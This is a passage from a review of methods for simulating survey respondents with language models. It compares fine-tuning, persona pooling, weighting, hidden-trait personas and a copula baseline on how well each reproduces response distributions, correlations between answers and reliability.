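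That weakens the case for training a model if the aim is accuracy. With the older models that Suh and colleagues tested, putting example distributions in the prompt helped little and often made predictions worse. A strong current model apparently learns from a few examples what a smaller one needs millions of distributions to learn. The comparison is less reliable because the Claude models may have been trained on some of the published results. The specialized model still has practical advantages. It runs on a single 32-gigabyte graphics card, so a public authority can keep its data in-house and need not pay a provider for each answer.

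Generalization was also weaker than in the SubPOP tests. On a transit operator's survey, the group differences predicted by an earlier version of the model gave a larger error (0.062) than making no adjustment (0.051). Imam's remedy is to test the adjustments on some of a survey's questions and use the reference figure if they fail, which requires real answers to those questions.

### What matching totals leaves open

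Suppose half of a group supports a new tax and half supports the spending it would pay for. These totals don't determine how many people support both. Three of the possibilities are:

| Yes to both | Yes to the tax only | Yes to the spending only | No to both | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 37.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 1 |

A person's view of the tax is no help in predicting their view of the spending in the top row, but predicts it perfectly in the bottom row. The SubPOP loss is zero in all three cases because it treats the questions separately and compares 50/50 with 50/50 for each. A model could therefore score perfectly on every question and every group without simulating a single realistic person.

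The result depends on how the researcher draws the answers. If they ask each question in a separate call and sample an option from the model's probabilities, they get the top row and the simulated people of Simulation B, whatever the truth is. If they include earlier answers in the prompt, the model will connect the two questions somehow, but the training did not teach it how strongly.

Narrower groups help a little, because differences between groups create correlations between answers. Suppose there are two parties of equal size. In one, 80 per cent support the tax and 80 per cent the spending; in the other, 20 per cent support each. Even if answers are independent within each party, the share supporting both is $(0.8^2+0.2^2)/2=34$ per cent, because members of the first party are more likely to support each policy. This gives a correlation of 0.36 across the two parties combined. Bang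 and colleagues effectively ran this experiment on real survey data, using their sampler that draws each answer from the party's distribution. Like a perfectly trained SubPOP model, the sampler matches the reference totals for each party by design. Correlations between unrelated issues were about half as strong in its answers as among people.

Using more attributes would recover more of the variation, but even 31 facts about a person explained only 19 per cent of it in the European answers that Suchecki and Florès studied. The remaining variation would be random draws.

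Park and colleagues only prompted the model in their main simulations, but they also fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model. Unlike SubPOP's training data, theirs paired each answer with the interview and survey of the person who gave it, so the model could tell people apart. A natural extension for group data would be to train on pairs of questions, using the share of each group that gives each combination of answers. Researchers could compute those shares from the anonymized individual records that Pew publishes. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) call for training methods that account for such connections between answers.

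### Correlations after training

Williams and colleagues tested whether improving the totals also improves the correlations. They compared two versions of Phi-3, a small language model. One was prompted to answer as a member of one of ten groups, such as Germans, women or liberals. The other, OpinionGPT, used a separate adapter for each group. Alan Akbik, a member of the team, and two other researchers had earlier trained these adapters on Reddit posts. Both versions answered 193 questions from the World Values Survey 500 times per group.

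OpinionGPT came closer than the prompted model to the real response distributions in eight of the ten groups. Its answers were often more varied than people's, while the prompted model tended to choose a single option. But OpinionGPT was worse at reproducing the correlations between questions. Williams and colleagues compared each model's pattern of correlations with the real one, on a measure where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no resemblance. OpinionGPT scored 0.09 and the prompted model 0.16, while two halves of the real data scored 0.999 against each other. When they grouped the questions into 12 topics, OpinionGPT's score fell to about zero.

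This is weaker evidence for the problem in the tax example than it appears. OpinionGPT learned from what people write online, not from survey distributions. More importantly, Williams and colleagues correlated the average answers of ten groups, not the answers of individuals. Averages follow from response distributions, so a model that matched every distribution exactly would also have passed their test. They found that a model can be closer to the totals overall and still get wrong which groups lean the same way on which questions. Because they sampled each answer separately, they could not test whether the model combines opinions realistically within a person.

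Shi and Haupt (2026) studied philosophers, whose views on different problems are a good test of whether simulated opinions are too consistent with one another. According to Bang and colleagues, the simulated philosophers' answers were too strongly correlated across questions. Shi and Haupt only partly corrected this with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely than the worse one. Preference training has a version of the same problem, because if each pair covers a single question, training can make each answer more plausible without teaching the model how weakly answers to different questions should correlate.

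Reproducing the correlations between answers doesn't necessarily require a language model. Bang and colleagues also cite Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), who did as well as the best simulated respondents using a Gaussian copula, a statistical formula that takes the totals for each question and the correlations between questions as separate inputs. Someone who has data on both can therefore generate consistent combinations of answers with little computation. This is harder for new questions, for which no correlations have been measured.

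### What the training costs

This method does best on privacy. It can work from tables that pollsters have already published, and no prompt contains anybody's life story or past answers. PARADE loses part of this advantage because it trains on individual records, although these are anonymized.

The data are free but limited. A quarter of SubPOP's training data brought 72 to 78 per cent of the improvement, so each further question adds less. Suh and colleagues estimate that lowering Mistral-7B's distance from 0.096 to 0.07 would take a dataset 25 times as large. SubPOP drew on 53 surveys and Pew conducts about 20 a year, so collecting that much data would take about 66 years at that rate. Using other pollsters' archives would reduce the time, but more data of the same kind won't eliminate the remaining error by itself.

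Training on whole distributions also requires access to a model's weights and probabilities, which excludes most of the strongest models. Where a provider offers fine-tuning on example answers, the method of making 100 copies might be a substitute. It did almost as well for Suh and colleagues, but it requires 100 times as much training.

A fine-tuned model can also become outdated, because it reflects opinion at the time of its surveys and a SubPOP prompt contains no information about later changes. Imam tested his model on 2,145 group results from surveys conducted after the release of the model he had started from. Most repeated older questions. The trained model's error was 4.6 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent for a rule that added each group's last published gap to the new national figure. For questions that pollsters ask regularly, earlier published results may be a better guide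 than a trained model.

A model trained to predict survey options may get worse at other things, such as holding a conversation or explaining an answer in character. Suh and colleagues report no test of this. Imam mixed ordinary conversation text into his training, which may limit the decline. Removing a LoRA adapter restores the original model, but a researcher who wants to interview a simulated respondent about an answer would need a model that can predict answers and converse at the same time.

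## Pooling several personas or several models

Pooling combines answers from several sources, either different models or one model prompted with different personas. Unlike fine-tuning, which trains one model to give a whole group's distribution of answers, pooling leaves the models unchanged. When the sources' answers differ, the combined answers spread out.

### Where the extra spread comes from

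Suppose source $j$ supplies a share $w_j$ of the answers, and its own answers have mean $\mu_j$ and variance $\sigma_j^2$. If the mean of all the answers is $\mu$, their variance is

$$\underbrace{\sum_j w_j\sigma_j^2}_{\text{inside the sources}}+\underbrace{\sum_j w_j(\mu_j-\mu)^2}_{\text{between the sources}}$$

This has the same form as the split within and between persons, with models or personas in place of persons.

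Suppose three models answer the five-point question from the first section, and one always answers 2, another always 3 and the third always 4. Each model's answers have zero variance, but a pool with equal shares from each has a mean of 3 and a variance of $(1+0+1)/3=0.67$. The researcher has to keep the answers separate, because averaging them would give 3 every time.

The pool is also closer to the real group, whose answers divide 10/20/40/20/10. Its Wasserstein distance from the real group is 0.27, compared with 0.8 for the model that always answers 3 and 1.2 for each of the other two.

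But this spread comes from differences between models, not between people. If the researcher picks a model at random for every answer, a simulated person can answer 2 today and 4 tomorrow, as in Simulation B. Assigning each person one model permanently would make the answers perfectly repeatable, so the pool would pass a reliability test. But a person's answers to this and other questions would still depend on which model they happened to get. The pool also contains nobody who answers 1 or 5, and reweighting it cannot add them.

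### Mixture of Personas

Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation*, try to make the random draws resemble a real population. Their method writes texts such as film reviews. For each new text, a program draws a persona that stands for part of the population, then a real text to serve as an example, and gives both to the model. The probability of writing text $y$ about film $x$ is

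$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{k}\pi_k\sum_{j}\Omega_{kj}\;p_{\text{LM}}(y\mid g_k,x_j,y_j,x)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the chance of drawing persona $g_k$, and $\Omega_{kj}$ is the chance of then drawing example $j$, a real review $y_j$ of film $x_j$. Without the examples, the formula reduces to a plain mixture of personas, $\sum_k\pi_k\,p_{\text{LM}}(y\mid g_k,x)$.

To create the personas, a program sorts real texts into 100 clusters, and a language model describes the kind of person behind each. A small network then learns the two sets of probabilities that make the real texts as likely as possible, while the language model stays unchanged. During training, the program hides the text it is predicting so that the text can't serve as its own example. With 100 personas and 1,000 examples, there are 100,000 combinations per text, so the program evaluates only the four most likely.

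Bui and colleagues tested the method on news articles, restaurant reviews and two sets of film reviews, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct to write 5,000 texts for each. They compared it with four other ways of prompting: a plain request (ZeroGen), randomly varied attributes (AttrPrompt), earlier synthetic texts as examples (ProGen), and examples chosen to suit a persona (PICLe). They then converted the real and synthetic texts into vectors and measured the distance between them. Across the four datasets, the distance was 46 to 69 per cent smaller for their method than for the best competitor on each.

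Results for variants of the method on the news articles show where the gain comes from. The last column compares how much the texts in each set differ from one another.

| | Distance from real texts (lower is better) | Overlap with real texts (1 is best) | Error in variety (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3.535 | 0.587 | 0.241 |
| Personas, no real examples | 3.694 | 0.552 | 0.560 |
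| Random personas, most similar examples | 1.814 | 0.622 | 0.061 |
| Full method | 0.951 | 0.871 | 0.069 |

Personas alone did worse than a plain request, even with learned probabilities and descriptions based on the same news, so the real examples were essential. The third row shows that a simulation can get the amount of variety almost exactly right even when its texts match the real ones much less well.

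Some of the advantage over the competitors may come from access to real texts of the kind used in the test, which the plain request and AttrPrompt lacked. The test also included no surveys or repeated questions. Giving each simulated respondent a fixed persona and example might make the differences last, but Bui and colleagues did not try this.

### Prompts to Proxies

Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, use weights instead of random draws. They generate about 300 personas, have each one answer a survey, and calculate the weights that make the combined answers match the published totals, so no single persona has to resemble a real member of the population.

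The first stage collects personas that disagree, without using human answers. It starts from a bank of attributes grouped by subject, such as economics, politics or personality. A language model adds attributes based on the survey questions, and another model writes ten one- or two-sentence personas for each subject. The program then checks how evenly the personas' answers to each question are spread across the options. It requests more personas for the subjects that produce the most disagreement, especially on questions where the other personas agree, and looks for new attributes that might divide opinion on the three least varied questions.

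The second stage uses the lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to zero:

$$\min_{w}\;\sum_{i,k}\Big(r_{ik}-\sum_j w_j d_{j,ik}\Big)^2+\alpha\sum_j|w_j|$$

The real share choosing option $k$ on question $i$ is $r_{ik}$, and $d_{j,ik}$ is 1 if persona $j$ chose that option and 0 otherwise. The first term measures the mismatch between the predicted and real shares. The second penalizes every weight, so a persona stays only if it improves the match enough. Another penalty keeps the predicted shares for each question adding up to about 100 per cent.

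Wang, Khoo and Wang tested this on 14 surveys from Pew's American Trends Panel. They used 85 per cent of each survey's questions to build the pool and set the weights, and the rest for testing. The mean squared error was 0.014, or roughly 12 percentage points per answer option. With the same weighting procedure, the error was 0.025 for personas that a model wrote from the survey topic alone and 0.029 for personas based on census data.

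Weighting mattered more than pooling by itself. On the survey about trust in science, asking the model 300 times to answer as an average American gave an error of 0.092. A simple average of 300 varied personas reduced this to 0.033, and weighting them reduced it to 0.009. The lasso kept 58 of the 300 personas in one run on that survey, and about 106 on average across all 14 surveys.

#### Do the weights find real kinds of people?

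Wang, Khoo and Wang built artificial populations from some of their personas to check whether the lasso would select the same ones. When it had fewer answers to compare for each persona, it chose other personas more often, but the totals became only slightly less accurate. Accurate totals are therefore weak evidence that the simulation contains the right personas.

In one test, reweighted personas written for the United States matched Hong Kong's totals better on average than personas written for Hong Kong. The Hong Kong personas did better more often on questions where the two populations differed most. The weighting formula allows negative weights, which make no sense as shares of a population.

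Another variant adds an imaginary respondent who is equally likely to choose any option. This halved the number of personas kept, to about 52, and reduced the error from 0.0142 to 0.0130. It helped even more when researchers fitted separate weights for American subgroups. There, it gave the method a Wasserstein distance similar to that of the fine-tuned SubPOP model, which had been clearly more accurate than the original method. SubPOP's result was still more impressive because it used no answers from the surveys in the test. The imaginary respondent received 37 to 41 per cent of the weight on average, so much of the improved match came from pure randomness.

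### Personas from shopping and survey records

Both Bui and colleagues and Wang, Khoo and Wang used data from the population they wanted to simulate. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* tests what happens when researchers have less suitable data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reads one person's film reviews, purchases or survey answers, describes that person, and guesses 11 demographic attributes, rating its confidence in each. To simulate a group such as Republicans, the method uses the 30 personas that Claude most confidently identifies as Republican. Each persona gives a percentage for every answer option, and the method averages each option's percentages across the personas.

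The table shows the share of General Social Survey (GSS) answers that would have to change to match the real distribution. The last column is for a prompt that gives only the attribute defining the group, such as "You are Male".

| Source of the personas | Personas | One attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.169 | 0.151 |
| Shopping histories | 0.163 | 0.151 |
| Pew survey on guns | 0.167 | 0.151 |
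| The same survey, with personas sorted by true demographics | 0.154 | 0.151 |
| 80% of the GSS questions | 0.163 | 0.149 |
| The same questions, plus true demographics | 0.134 | 0.149 |

The first three rows represent low access, where researchers have only outside data. Sorting by true demographics, which requires a middle level of access, reduced the error in all 12 combinations of source and target survey but beat the one-attribute prompt in only six. With high access, researchers have some of the answers from the survey they want to simulate. Personas based on 80 per cent of the questions still did worse than the one-attribute prompt unless Claude also received the person's true demographics. With those added, the personas did better than the one-attribute prompt in all three repetitions, each of which used a different selection of questions.

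These results measure totals, and the one-attribute prompt shows that a good total requires little variety between simulated people. The researchers ran that prompt 30 times per group at temperature 0, so the runs should have given almost the same percentages, and nearly all the spread was within the distribution each run stated. *Data-Driven Personas* argues that a pool of personas can represent differences within a group better than one description can, but does not measure whether the personas' answers differ as people's do. Choosing the personas whose group is most obvious may even reduce these differences, since unusual members of a group are harder to identify.

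#### Stated percentages or counted choices

In a pilot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-70B, the researchers compared averaging the personas' percentages with having each persona choose one answer and counting the choices. Averaging did better whether they used 30, 50 or 100 personas, and using more than 30 brought little improvement. When the personas chose single answers, many options on the 964 questions received no votes.

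Suppose each of 30 personas gives "yes" a probability of 55 per cent and "no" 45 per cent. If each must choose the more likely answer, all 30 choose "yes". Averaging the percentages gives a split of 55 to 45, even if the personas are all identical. The pilot made such agreement likely because its personas were based on a single demographic attribute.

### Models describe groups better than they simulate them

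The pilot's results agree with those of a broader comparison, *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024). It estimated the distribution of a group's answers in three ways: asking the model for percentages, having it write 30 answers in a row as if sampled from the group, and reading the probabilities it gave to the option letters. The questions covered American opinion, opinion in other countries, and interest in reading particular books. The table gives the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match the group's real answers.

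| | Stated percentages | 30 written answers | Letter probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

The models' error was 9 to 44 per cent higher when they wrote out a sample than when they stated percentages. The letter probabilities were worse than a uniform guess, which scored 0.363. In a simpler test, Meister and colleagues told a model how often a biased coin lands heads. The model could state this chance and write a suitable series of heads and tails, but the probability it assigned to the letter H was far off. These models had not been trained on survey data like SubPOP.

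Part of the difference between the first two columns is sampling noise. Even thirty answers drawn from the true distribution would be off by 0.115 on average. If this noise combines with a model's other errors as independent errors usually do, it accounts for about half of the difference for GPT-4 and just over a quarter for Opus. These models are old, but the more recent comparison by Chen and colleagues also favoured stated percentages.

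Meister and colleagues advise researchers to ask the model for the percentages and draw the individual answers with a separate program. That should improve the totals, but drawing the answers to each question independently would again produce Simulation B. The percentages are also just an informed guess about other people. On the American opinion and book questions, crowd workers who guessed the distributions had an error of 0.250, and GPT-4 had an error of 0.204. Meister and colleagues doubt that anyone should base social science on such guesses.

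### Errors that the whole pool shares

Suppose source $j$ misses a group's average by $b+e_j$, where $b$ is an error that all the sources have in common. The pool then misses it by

$$b+\sum_j w_j e_j$$

Errors in opposite directions can cancel, but $b$ stays the same however many sources the researcher adds.

When five different models answered the book questions as Democrats, they gave "very unlikely to read" an average probability of 13 per cent, although real Democrats chose it 33 per cent of the time. They gave "very likely" 25 per cent, compared with 12 per cent among real Democrats. Combining the five models did not remove the stereotype that Democrats are well read, but giving the models the group's real answers to five similar questions reduced it.

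Fitted weights can counter a bias that most personas share if some personas don't share it. But the Gemini-based pools for Hong Kong still leaned towards American answers after weighting. Correcting a bias also requires real answers to show its direction.

### Calls, survey data and privacy

Prompts to Proxies is cheap to run. Collecting some 30,000 answers, from 300 personas on about 100 questions, cost about $0.80 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Later questions need only the personas that the lasso kept, which saves roughly two thirds of the calls per question. Calls add up faster when stated percentages are averaged over 30 personas for every group. The GSS test needed 68,400 calls for its 2,280 combinations of question and group, though one call per combination would have done almost as well with the one-attribute prompt.

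Both methods need data from real people, which is harder to get than model calls. The weights in Prompts to Proxies require published totals for most of a survey's questions, and they work best for other questions in the same survey. When Wang, Khoo and Wang fitted them to questions on general attitudes and religion and tested them on politics, the error was 0.022 for the United States and 0.025 for Britain, compared with about 0.015 and 0.014 when they split the questions at random. Mixture of Personas requires a collection of real texts and, for training, a model whose output probabilities are available. Once trained, its network also worked with two other models, and one of them, Gemma 2, matched the real news articles better than the original Llama did.

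Prompts to Proxies also carries the least privacy risk, since it uses invented personas and public totals. Mixture of Personas does not require identifying the writers of its examples, but it puts their texts into prompts, and the model could repeat identifying details. Personas based on individual records carry more risk. *Data-Driven Personas* prints one that describes a 33-year-old Black man in the Northeast who works in school administration, has never married and has two children. The researchers have released their code but not the personas linked to individual records, because these could help someone identify the people they describe.

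## Giving each simulated person stable hidden traits

Bang and colleagues give every simulated respondent views of their own, whereas in a pool the answers depend on which model or persona happens to supply them. In their method, called Latent-Predisposition Personas, a program draws hidden traits at random for each respondent before the survey starts and writes them into the persona, where they stay for every question. They also used it to compare most of the prompting remedies on the same surveys, measuring reliability as well as correlations.

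### Why party explains too much

The design follows Converse's finding that only politically engaged people tend to hold consistent sets of opinions. A less engaged Democrat may want both stricter rules for banks and lower taxes without seeing a conflict.

Simulated people rarely combine opinions like this. Bang and colleagues gave three models the age, sex, race, education, party and ideology of real survey participants. The simulated opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance. The standard deviation within each party was 41 to 91 per cent of that among real people. The closed frontier model, GPT-6.1-Sol, was the most extreme on every measure.

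In the main survey, 622 American participants from the crowd-work site Mechanical Turk answered 14 questions on climate, bank regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. Most answered again ten days later, which provides the human reliability figure. The other two surveys are the 2024 General Social Survey (GSS) and a survey on federal spending in five areas.

### From random traits to an answer

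Each simulated respondent gets three kinds of hidden trait:

- **Political engagement** is high for 25 per cent of respondents, middling for 35 per cent and low for 40 per cent.
- **Values.** Six values, such as tradition, security and personal success, are each "not very", "somewhat" or "very" important, with equal probability.
- **Deviations from the party line.** For each issue, the persona says whether the respondent is more liberal or more conservative than people with similar politics, and by how much.

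The program sets each deviation by drawing a number $z$ from a standard normal distribution. The respondent's views are "about the same" as those of similar people if $|z|<0.4k$, "noticeably" different if $|z|>1.2k$, and "somewhat" different in between. The scale $k$ is 1.6 for middling engagement and 0.6 for low engagement. As a result, respondents with low engagement differ at least somewhat from similar people on 81 per cent of issues, those with middling engagement on 52 per cent, and highly engaged respondents on none.

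Bang and colleagues print one persona of a White man in his thirties who is a college graduate and strong Democrat. The draws made him someone who rarely follows politics and who considers fairness very important, but not personal success. He is noticeably more liberal than similar people on regulating banks, somewhat more conservative on climate, and noticeably more conservative on taxes. His demographic details and party come from a real participant, but everything else is invented without using that participant's answers.

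Suppose a survey asks him about a tax cut. The model reads the persona and the question, and the program records the probability of each option. It then applies a temperature of $T=0.15$, which makes each probability $p_k$ proportional to $p_k^{1/0.15}$. This raises the probability of the most likely answers, so each person answers more consistently.

The last step, calibration, adjusts the answers to match published figures, either for the whole population or, in the main tests, separately for Democrats, independents and Republicans. The program moves answers along the scale as little as possible, without changing their order. The table shows the tax question at each step, with invented numbers.

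| | Strongly oppose | Oppose | Support | Strongly support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His probabilities from the model | 10% | 35% | 45% | 10% |
| After sharpening | 0% | 16% | 84% | 0% |
| All simulated Democrats, after sharpening | 30% | 45% | 25% | 0% |
| Real Democrats, from a published table | 25% | 45% | 25% | 5% |
| His probabilities after calibration | 0% | 14% | 69% | 17% |

Too few simulated Democrats strongly support the tax cut, so a fifth of the "support" answers become "strongly support". A ninth of the "oppose" answers become "support" to replace them, and a sixth of the "strongly oppose" answers become "oppose". The man ends up among the Democrats who most favour the cut.

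Sharpening raises the chance that he gives the same answer twice from 34 to 73 per cent, and calibration lowers it to 53 per cent. Calibration adds randomness because it has to split one simulated answer between two real ones. If every simulated Democrat had answered "oppose", calibration would have had to split that answer four ways, and each Democrat's answer would have become a random draw from the party's distribution, as in Simulation B. Calibration can only preserve existing differences between people, so the simulated people need their traits before it is applied.

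### Why equal reliability matters

Random answers weaken correlations. If the stable parts of people's answers to two questions correlate at $r$, and the questions have reliabilities $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, the correlation between the answers themselves is

$$r\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}$$

provided that the noise in the two answers is unrelated. Suppose the real answers correlate at 0.2 but the stable views of the simulated people correlate at 0.6. At a reliability of 0.9 the simulated answers correlate at 0.54, which is obviously wrong. At a reliability of one third they correlate at 0.2, and the simulation looks perfect.

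Bang and colleagues therefore ran every method at settings ranging from very random to very consistent, and compared correlation errors at equal reliability. They calibrated all methods to the same party tables.

The first two columns below give each method's results on the main survey with Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, at the setting that best balanced correlations and reliability. The last two give the results after Bang and colleagues sharpened the answers until they were about as reliable as people's. Reliability is relative to the human figure.

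| | Correlation error | Reliability | Error after more sharpening | Reliability after more sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile with higher temperature | 1.48 | 0.34 | – | – |
| Instruction to be diverse | 1.52 | 0.44 | 2.24 | 0.93 |
| Short first-person backstory | 1.51 | 0.33 | 2.51 | 0.95 |
| Life story written to fit the profile | 1.46 | 0.43 | 2.29 | 0.99 |
| Anthology, rebuilt | 1.87 | 0.59 | – | – |
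| Hidden traits | 1.68 | 0.95 | – | – |
| Human floor | 1.10 | 1.00 | – | – |

Most of the usual remedies look slightly better than hidden traits in the first column, but the differences are within sampling error. When the simulated people have to answer consistently, at 90 per cent of human reliability, hidden traits have an error of 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative. This removes about half of that alternative's error above the human floor.

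The comparison came out the same way for both open models on all three surveys:

| Correlation error at 90% of human reliability | Human floor | Hidden traits | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main survey, Qwen | 1.10 | 1.65 | 2.15 |
| Main survey, Gemma | 1.10 | 1.70 | 2.16 |
| GSS, Qwen | 0.72 | 1.11 | 1.36 |
| GSS, Gemma | 0.72 | 0.95 | 1.39 |
| Federal spending, Qwen | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
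| Federal spending, Gemma | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The advantage is clear in the first four rows and uncertain in the last two. In the last row, hidden traits had the lowest error in only 76 per cent of the random half-samples that Bang and colleagues drew to measure uncertainty.

These tests show whether each simulated person's answers are consistent with one another and stable over time. They don't measure how well each method reproduces the spread of answers within each party, because calibration to party tables gives every method the right spread.

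### Opinions that change by accident

When reliability is low, a researcher who simulates a panel might mistake inconsistent answers for a real shift in opinion. When people retook the main survey after ten days, their answers crossed the scale's midpoint in 8.1 per cent of cases. With Qwen, the answers of simulated respondents built with the usual remedies did so in 14.9 to 18.1 per cent of cases, although nothing had happened between the two rounds. With hidden traits, the figure was 7.4 per cent.

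Repeating the identical prompt may make a simulated person look more consistent than they are, so Bang and colleagues also repeated the questions in different words. Hidden traits preserved more reliability than any alternative, up to 0.90 of the human figure on Qwen, compared with 0.86 for the best alternative.

Gemma's respondents with hidden traits had the opposite problem, changing sides in only 0.4 per cent of cases. This happened because Bang and colleagues had chosen the amount of sharpening to suit Qwen, and Gemma's probabilities were already concentrated. Even with a bare profile, Gemma's respondents were about as reliable as people on the main survey, but they were too alike in how they combined opinions, with a correlation error of 2.64. So a profile alone produces ideologues in both models, while the remedies make simulated people erratic mainly in Qwen.

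### Which parts of the method do the work

Bang and colleagues removed or replaced one part at a time on the main survey, leaving the rest unchanged:

| | Error, Qwen | Reliability, Qwen | Error, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.68 | 0.95 | 1.84 |
| No deviations from the party line | 1.85 | 0.83 | 2.36 |
| No values | 1.78 | 1.02 | 1.74 |
| Deviations unrelated to engagement | 1.60 | 0.84 | 1.79 |
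| No sharpening | 1.50 | 0.54 | 1.83 |
| Hobbies and routines instead of traits | 2.10 | 0.80 | 2.51 |

The deviations do the most to separate the personas' political opinions. Hobbies and routines make the persona descriptions just as long and as different from one another, but separate those opinions far less.

The evidence is weaker for tying deviations to engagement, the part of the method taken most directly from Converse. This made Qwen's answers more reliable but slightly raised the correlation error on both models. On the spending survey with Qwen, it kept correlations between issues at 0.91 of their strength in human data, compared with 0.58 without it. Changing the shares of simulated people with high and low engagement hardly affected the error, so the method does not depend on getting those shares right.

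One hidden trait is not enough to make simulated people vary realistically. When Bang and colleagues gave each simulated person a single score for how liberal or conservative they were, Qwen's error at 90 per cent of human reliability was 2.30. The score makes members of a party differ, but it moves all of a person's opinions in the same direction, and the correlations between issues stay too strong.

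The traits also do not carry over to issues the persona leaves out. In one test on Qwen, the persona stated deviations from the party line on climate, banks and infrastructure but not on veterans' care or taxes. The correlations between the two omitted issues and the rest were 1.53 times as strong as among people, almost the same as with a bare profile (1.55). Stating all five deviations reduced this to 1.21. A real person's unusual view on one subject often helps predict their view on another, but here the model followed the party line wherever the persona did not state an exception.

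### Reactions to a message

A researcher may also want to know how people would react to a message. Bang and colleagues simulated an experiment in which people read a news-style text on crime, terrorism, health care or the economy and rated how much the government should spend. Among real participants, reading about a subject changed their ratings of spending on that subject by an average of 0.10 standard deviations.

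| Average effect on the subject of the text | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Real participants | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Profile only | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Hidden traits | 0.39 | 0.31 |

The simulations reacted far too strongly, and hidden traits removed 40 to 50 per cent of the excess. When sharpening and calibration were added, the effect on Qwen rose again to 0.48. Qwen got the relative size of the effects about right with and without the traits.

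Bang and colleagues divided all of these effects by the human standard deviation, so too little spread in the models' answers can't explain why the effects are inflated. The text itself shifts the models' answers too much, as it did in Park and colleagues' experiments.

### Limits of the comparison

Bang and colleagues designed the method and ran the comparison. They tried 32 versions of their own persona on half of the main survey's participants, while most of the alternatives had a fixed text. They limited this advantage by reusing the chosen version in the other two surveys, changing only the names of the issues.

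Bang and colleagues tested a modified version of Anthology. They had no base versions of their models, and the instruction-tuned versions responded to "Tell me about yourself" by describing themselves as an AI. The researchers therefore asked the models to answer as a randomly chosen American adult and collected 400 stories. They also omitted the participant's profile, which Moon and colleagues had included in the prompt. The result shows only that invented stories from assistant models are a weak remedy.

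All three surveys are American and political, so party is the main dividing line. The method might need different traits for a country with many parties, or for questions about shopping or health.

Hidden traits failed most clearly with GPT-6.1-Sol. They reduced its correlation error from 3.91 to 2.47 when only the totals were used for calibration, but with party tables they did worse than a simpler persona (2.22 against 1.91). The model applied a stated deviation to every question on the subject, so answers to related questions correlated twice as strongly as among people. Sharpening was not possible because the model answered all the questions in one call without exposing its probabilities. It would have added little anyway, since the model's answers were already at least as consistent as people's.

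The method therefore suits open models better than the strongest closed ones. It also takes little compute. On one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, Qwen simulated 311 respondents answering 14 questions in about 25 minutes. The method needs only a demographic and political profile for each respondent and published tables for each question, not life stories or earlier answers.

When Bang and colleagues calibrated only to the totals, without party tables, the gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans on the GSS and the spending survey shrank to 65 to 83 per cent of the real one. The tables in the main tests came from the other half of the same sample, which made the tests easier than real use would be. When the tables came from the 2022 GSS instead, hidden traits still did better than the alternatives at equal reliability (1.17 against 1.42 on Qwen).

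The differences between simulated people are stable but arbitrary, because the traits are drawn without regard to the profile. An older person is no more likely to value tradition than a younger one, and a strong partisan is no more likely to follow politics. The traits also don't describe the real participant whose profile the persona uses. A researcher can therefore study the simulated population, but can't use a simulated person to predict what a particular real person thinks.

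### How much of this needs a language model?

Since the hidden-traits method relies so heavily on random traits and published tables, a statistical program might be able to replace the language model. The simplest such program is the sampler that draws every answer from the party's real distribution. Its correlation error on the main survey was 1.97, worse than the 1.68 of hidden traits but better than the 2.15 of the best alternative at near-human reliability. A program without persistent individuals can thus come closer to the real correlations than a language model whose respondents consistently follow their party.

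Bang and colleagues also tested adding the deviations after the model had answered from the profile alone. A program shifted the model's probabilities in the liberal or conservative direction on each issue. At 90 per cent of human reliability, this gave an error of 1.74 on Qwen, close to the full method's 1.65. On Gemma, the error was 2.46, compared with 1.70 for the full method and 2.51 for the profile alone. Giving the model the traits therefore reduced the error only slightly on Qwen, but it accounted for almost all of the full method's improvement over the profile alone on Gemma.

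#### Generating people with a copula

A Gaussian copula combines the answer totals for each question with the correlations between questions. For every simulated person, the program draws one number per question from a normal distribution, and the numbers for related questions tend to be high or low together. It then turns each number into a rank in the population and looks up the answer that people at that rank gave.

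In the group whose answers to a five-point question divide 10/20/40/20/10, the lowest 10 per cent of ranks get answer 1, the next 20 per cent get answer 2, and so on. A person at the 80th percentile therefore gets answer 4. If people who score high on this question also tend to score high on another, the same person will probably rank high there too. The program can assign these answers without any information about the topic of either question.

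*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compared this with 37 language models. The real data came from 263 Lithuanian employees who answered 68 questions on their work performance, engagement and attitudes to change. Each language model received 11 facts about an employee, such as age, role and sector, and answered as that person. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the distribution of answers, the correlations, the internal consistency of one scale, the pathway from attitudes through engagement to performance, and differences between demographic groups.

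| | Score |
|---|---|
| Real answers of the 100 employees simulated | 0.886 |
| Copula fitted to the other 163 employees | 0.824 |
| Best language model | 0.814 |
| Worst language model | 0.586 |
| Each question drawn separately from the real totals | 0.444 |

The second row is the fair comparison because that copula was fitted without data from the people it simulated. A copula fitted to all 263 employees scored 0.936, higher than the real answers of the 100, because it was scored against the same data it was fitted to.

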